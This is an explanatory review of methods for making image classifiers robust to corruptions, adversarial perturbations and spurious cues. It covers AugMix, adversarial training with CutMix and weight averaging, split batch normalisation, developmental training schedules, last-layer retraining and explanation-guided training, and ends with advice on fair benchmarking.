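If a modified training method makes a network more robust without lowering its accuracy, the earlier loss of robustness was not necessary for that accuracy. For example, colour distortion improved accuracy on both photographs and sketches, and removing batch normalisation from adversarial training improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. One such result shows that the trade-off is avoidable in that setting, provided the baseline is fair. A fair baseline is needed because longer training or extra data can raise both accuracy and robustness without any change to the heuristic in question.

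### Mixing altered copies of the same image

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an augmentation method intended to improve robustness to corruptions without lowering clean accuracy. The method makes three copies of each training image and applies one to three random operations, such as rotation, to each copy. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and the blending limits this damage while keeping the training images varied.

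The training loss also penalises the network when its output differs between the original and two AugMix versions of it:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

Here $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities for the three versions, and $M$ is their average. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far each is from $M$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "cat" 90% on the original and 60% on both altered versions. The average is 70%, and the penalty is about 0.054 times $\lambda$. If all three outputs agree, the penalty is zero.

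Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that resembles a test corruption, including noise, blur and changes in contrast or brightness. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over four networks and converted from error rates.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Cutout | 95.1% | 69.8% |
| CutMix | 95.0% | 69.7% |
| Mixup | 94.8% | 76.5% |
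| AutoAugment | 95.0% | 74.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 72.8% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 87.5% |

Cutout and CutMix slightly raised accuracy on clean images and slightly lowered it on corrupted ones, which is consistent with the worry that these methods encourage shortcuts. Mixup, AutoAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on both. AugMix's gain on corrupted images was far larger than any of the differences in clean accuracy.

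On ImageNet, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6% and lowered its mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. Mean corruption error is the network's error rate on each corruption divided by AlexNet's, averaged over all corruptions. The network improved on all 15 corruptions, including fog and low contrast, where Yin and colleagues had found that noise augmentation hurts performance.

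The ImageNet comparison may favour AugMix, which trained for 180 epochs and processes three versions of each image at every step, while the standard network seems to have trained for fewer epochs. AutoAugment also trained for 180 epochs and reached 77.2% clean accuracy and a corruption error of 72.7, so the number of epochs does not explain AugMix's advantage over it. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because all methods trained for the same number of epochs. On a WideResNet, mixing the copies without the extra penalty lowered the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the varied images, not from the additional computation that the penalty requires.

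AugMix raises clean accuracy less dependably than it raises accuracy on corrupted images. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) retested it on CIFAR-10 in *DFM-X*. Clean accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4% in a ResNet-18 but fell from 93.0% to 92.2% in a ResNet-34. Accuracy on corrupted images rose in both, by 6.0 points in the ResNet-18 and 3.9 in the ResNet-34.

Their own method, DFM-X, targets frequency shortcuts. It first trains a network and finds the frequencies that matter most for each class. It then filters some training images so that only the frequencies typical of another class remain, but keeps the images' original labels, which makes those frequencies a less reliable sign of the other class. With 30% of the images filtered, the ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.8% on clean images and from 79.8% to 82.3% on corrupted ones. Combining DFM-X with AugMix gave 93.5% on clean images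 and 86.4% on corrupted ones.

Robustness to corruptions does not imply freedom from other shortcuts, as AugMix's 70-point drop in the UrbanCars experiment showed.

### Augmentation in adversarial training

For some time, data augmentation seemed to be little help in adversarial training. Three earlier studies had found no benefit from anything beyond small random shifts of the image. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, explained this failure and found a way to overcome it.

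During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, even though accuracy on attacked training images and on clean images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting, and the usual remedy is to stop training at the peak. Mixup prevented the decline but did not raise the peak, so it appeared useless to anyone who already stopped early.

Rebuffi and colleagues combined augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the weights $\theta$, the training program keeps a running average $\theta'$, which it updates at every step and uses for testing:

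$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Averaging weights has much the same effect as combining the answers of several networks, which helps most when the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. With small shifts alone, the later networks are less robust, so including them makes the averaged network less robust. With CutMix, robustness stays level late in training. Three networks saved during one CutMix run were about equally accurate under attack, but on 10,000 images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

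The next table gives the accuracy of a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The figure for CutMix without averaging is calculated from a reported difference.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random shifts | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

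CutMix looks slightly harmful without averaging but is clearly the best of the three with it. In the same table, random shifts, a mild form of cropping, raised accuracy under attack by 11 points without averaging. These shifts move the picture by at most four pixels, so they hide much less of the object than the standard ImageNet crops that lowered shape bias.

CutMix also raised clean accuracy, but only in larger networks. Both sides of the next comparison use weight averaging.

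| Network | Clean accuracy, shifts → CutMix | Under attack, shifts → CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.1% → 80.6% | 50.5% → 52.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.7% → 83.4% | 52.5% → 54.8% |
| WideResNet, 28 layers | 84.3% → 86.1% | 54.4% → 57.5% |
| WideResNet, 70 layers | 86.0% → 87.3% | 57.2% → 60.1% |

One likely reason is that adversarial training already strains a small network's capacity, and harder training images strain it further. In the larger networks, the same change improved both accuracy and robustness with almost no overhead, since a running average only requires a second copy of the weights.

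However, the larger trade-off remains. Ordinary training gives wide networks about 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly nine points more than the best result here. Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Rebuffi and colleagues used ten attack steps per batch for 400 epochs. Like AugMix, this result is several years old, so it is evidence that augmentation and robustness are compatible but doesn't show which method is best in 2026.

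### Separate normalisation for strong and weak augmentation

Strongly augmented images look quite unlike test images, so the statistics that batch normalisation collects from them may not suit test images. Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, tried to correct this by giving a network two sets of normalisation layers. Each training batch goes through the network twice, once with strong augmentation (RandAugment) and an auxiliary set of layers, and once with weaker augmentation and the main set. The two passes share all other weights, and the network uses only the main set at test time.

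Using unaltered images for the main set lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 compared with RandAugment alone, perhaps because the network overfitted to them. Altering them with flips, small shifts and Cutout raised accuracy. In the next table, lower corruption error is better, and the ImageNet errors are relative to AlexNet's.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, RandAugment → split | Corruption error, RandAugment → split |
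|---|---|---|
| Narrow WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.8% → 96.3% | 15.9% → 19.1% |
| Wide WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% → 97.6% | 13.2% → 17.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.6% → 77.9% | 70.8 → 69.2 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose by less than about half a point, while errors on corrupted images rose by 3 to 4 per hundred. Critics of heuristics describe this trade-off, but it did not appear on ImageNet. The main set of layers was especially sensitive to high-frequency noise. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the split network gained accuracy by making better use of fine detail, which RandAugment trains networks to rely on less.

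In their controls, two batches of RandAugment images per step with one set of layers gave the same 95.8% as one batch, so the doubled computation alone did not help. Adding weakly augmented images without splitting the layers gave 96.1%. Splitting only the means and variances added nothing, but splitting the learned scales and shifts as well gave 96.3%. Little of the improvement is therefore explained by the original reason for the method, that the stored statistics do not match the test images. The scales and shifts matter because they set how strongly the network uses each feature, as Mummadi and colleagues also found when they retrained only those values.

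Averaging the outputs from the two sets of layers removed most of the conflict. On CIFAR-10, it kept the gain in clean accuracy without losing robustness. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by a further 0.2 points and lowered corruption error by 2.4. But every test image must go through the network twice. Averaging two outputs often helps regardless of what the networks have learned, so a stricter test would compare the result with an average of two ordinary RandAugment networks.

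### Training images that follow the development of human vision

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the order in which a network sees fine detail. Babies see blurred images with little colour and low sensitivity to contrast, and their vision sharpens over years. From published measurements of people between birth and 25 years, Lu and colleagues built a schedule that alters the training images in three ways:

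- Blur decreases as simulated eyesight improves.
- Colour increases from greyscale to full colour.
- A threshold removes the weakest wave patterns from each image, and falls as sensitivity to contrast increases.

Test images always have full detail. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small data set and chose three versions, which they used on other data without further tuning. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, a standard ResNet-50 had 63.0% accuracy and a shape bias of 34%. The version that favours accuracy reached 65.0% accuracy and a shape bias of 70%. A balanced version raised shape bias to 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version that favours shape reached a shape bias of 90%.

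A network can thus double its shape bias and become slightly more accurate, whereas networks trained on stylised images had gained shape bias but lost a lot of accuracy. The version that favours shape, trained on ImageNet, also did better on a test in which an abstract shape is hidden in the arrangement of a natural scene. It identified 36% of these shapes, against 9% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylised images.

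Most of the robustness figures concern the balanced version. On images with the most severe noise, blur or weather effects, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network. Under the strongest PGD attack tested, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network. Lu and colleagues report that the other two versions, including the one that gained accuracy, also resist image damage better. The training images were blurred, so the improvement on blurred images is unsurprising. The gains on noise and weather are better evidence of robustness because the training schedule adds neither.

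The developmental schedule took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training and gave about twice the accuracy on images with heavy impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Adversarially trained networks did well against gradient-based attacks like those used in their training. Lu and colleagues tested with PGD, FGSM and a single-step method related to FGSM. A stronger combination of attacks, such as AutoAttack, might reduce the schedule's advantage over ordinary training.

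The contrast threshold accounts for most of the change in shape bias. In the same experiment, shape bias was 73% with the contrast threshold alone, 41% with blur alone and 85% with all three alterations together. When Lu and colleagues presented the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order, shape bias was clearly lower than with the developmental order, so the schedule does more than ordinary augmentation with the same operations. That comparison measured shape bias, so it is less clear how much the order contributes to robustness.

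### Retraining only the last layer

The previous methods change what the network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether an ordinarily trained network has already learned the features it needs. The last layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. If the network has learned features of both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight, changing the last layer's weights should be enough to correct this.

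The first test used Waterbirds, where about 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background. A normally trained ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on its worst group. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised the same network's score to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even when every training image had the usual background, removing the background at test time raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%, so the network could recognise the birds, but the background had been overriding that information.

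Deep feature reweighting discards a trained network's last layer and trains a new one on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. The earlier layers stay fixed.

| Data set | Worst group, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

In CelebA, blond men make up 1% of the training photographs, and the network had learned to use gender as a cue for hair colour. Training the new last layer takes very little computing time, but it requires images with group labels, which ordinary training doesn't use. Both networks were also pre-trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the useful features.

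Kirichenko and colleagues tested that possibility with small networks trained from scratch on images that each stacked an easy picture and a hard one. The easy picture was the spurious cue. When it matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the hard picture's class almost as well as a network trained on the hard picture alone. The method worked much less well when the easy picture always matched the label and the hard one was a photograph of a car or truck. A new last layer changes only the weight given to each feature, so it cannot restore a feature that the network never learned properly.

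The same limit appears on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and stylised photographs, and compared the resulting network with one trained on that mixture from the start.

| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | Renditions | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer retrained on the mixture | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
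| Whole network trained on the mixture | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 1.5 points. Retraining the last layer produced 3.4 of the 3.8 points gained on renditions, but only 0.9 of the 5.9 points gained on corrupted images. A standard network therefore already has features that work on cartoons and paintings but gives them too little weight. Resistance to noise and blur seems to depend on what the earlier layers learn.

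### Explanation-guided training and tests that reward shortcuts

Another approach, explanation-guided training, teaches the network which part of the image to use. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested several forms of it on artificial images. Each image showed a piece of clothing on a photographic background, with one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images.

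One study compared two uses of a mask that marks the clothing in an image. The first adds training images that show only the clothing on a plain background. The second penalises the network when its gradient map highlights pixels outside the clothing. When the shortcut no longer matched the class, the extra images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The penalty raised it by at most 1.6 points, although the share of the map inside the clothing rose by up to 14 points.

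A network can therefore learn to produce a more sensible map while still using the shortcut. The human-alignment loss of Fel and colleagues may have the same problem because it also trains on such maps, though it did make the networks' decisions more like people's. The extra images worked best against corner squares and backgrounds, which a mask can remove, and much less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

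Dembinsky and colleagues used two test sets. In the first, the shortcut matched the class as often as in training. In the second, it matched 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Guidance that improved accuracy on the second set often left accuracy on the first unchanged or lowered it.

Such a loss is partly a product of the test. Suppose a network follows the shortcut on a share $s$ of images, chosen at random, and recognises the object on the rest with accuracy $a$. If the shortcut matches the class with probability $p$, overall accuracy is

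$$s\,p + (1-s)\,a$$

This accuracy rises with $s$ whenever $p$ is greater than $a$. With $a = 90\%$ and $p = 95\%$, a network that follows the shortcut half the time scores 92.5%, and one that ignores it scores 90%. If the shortcut matches only by chance, the network that follows it half the time scores 50%, and the one that ignores it still scores 90%. Training that removes the reliance therefore lowers accuracy by 2.5 points on the usual test and raises it by 40 points when the shortcut matches only by chance, although the network's ability to recognise the object has not changed.

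A real network may use the tint as a shortcut only when the clothing is hard to identify, so the tint can raise the test score even if the network recognises most objects with better than 95% accuracy.

The drops in average accuracy after last-layer retraining probably have the same cause. The average on Waterbirds weights the groups by their share of the training data, so about 95% of it comes from birds on their usual backgrounds, where the background helps. Kirichenko and colleagues explain a small drop in accuracy on ImageNet photographs the same way, after they retrained a last layer on images with shuffled backgrounds. The carton watermark, by contrast, doesn't help a network on ImageNet's validation set, because no carton photograph there has it.

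This does not explain every trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Nobody has shown that the accuracy lost in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 comes from shortcuts, and some of it may come from fine details that belong to the object. The loss also matters in practice if the network will be used on images where the shortcut remains reliable. The measured drop in accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the loss in object recognition only if the test rewards the shortcut and the network's other abilities stay the same.

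### What a fair comparison must report

The same training method can look good or bad depending on which kind of robustness is measured. CutMix lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, raised accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training and weight averaging, and strengthened reliance on backgrounds in UrbanCars. Comparisons should therefore test corruptions, attacks, changes of data source and misleading cues separately. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes newer sets of corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. These help show whether an augmentation improves robustness only to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

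Papers should report accuracy on both clean and changed images as plain percentages. Some report the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, which can shrink because clean accuracy got worse. In the *DFM-X* experiments, adding the frequency filter to AugMix with 70% of images filtered lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.4% to 91.1% and raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 83.5% to 84.2%. The gap narrowed by 3 points, and about three quarters of that came from the loss of clean accuracy.

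Methods should be compared with equal compute and information, because extra amounts of either can easily produce small gains. Training for the same number of epochs does not ensure equal compute, since AugMix processes three versions of an image per step and split normalisation processes two. Merchant and colleagues dealt with this by giving the baseline a second batch. It is harder to equalise extra information, such as the group labels used in last-layer retraining or the mask for every object used in explanation-guided training.

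Repeated runs are needed to tell a gain of half a point from chance. Merchant and colleagues averaged ten runs on CIFAR-10, with a spread of about 0.1 points, so their gains of 0.3 and 0.5 points are credible. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy and shape bias on ecoset from one run of each version, although they repeated the main robustness tests three times. Dembinsky and colleagues trained at least five networks per setting, but they used accuracy on the test set without a reliable shortcut to choose the strength of the guidance, so the reported gains on that set are somewhat optimistic. Choosing the settings on separate images would avoid this.
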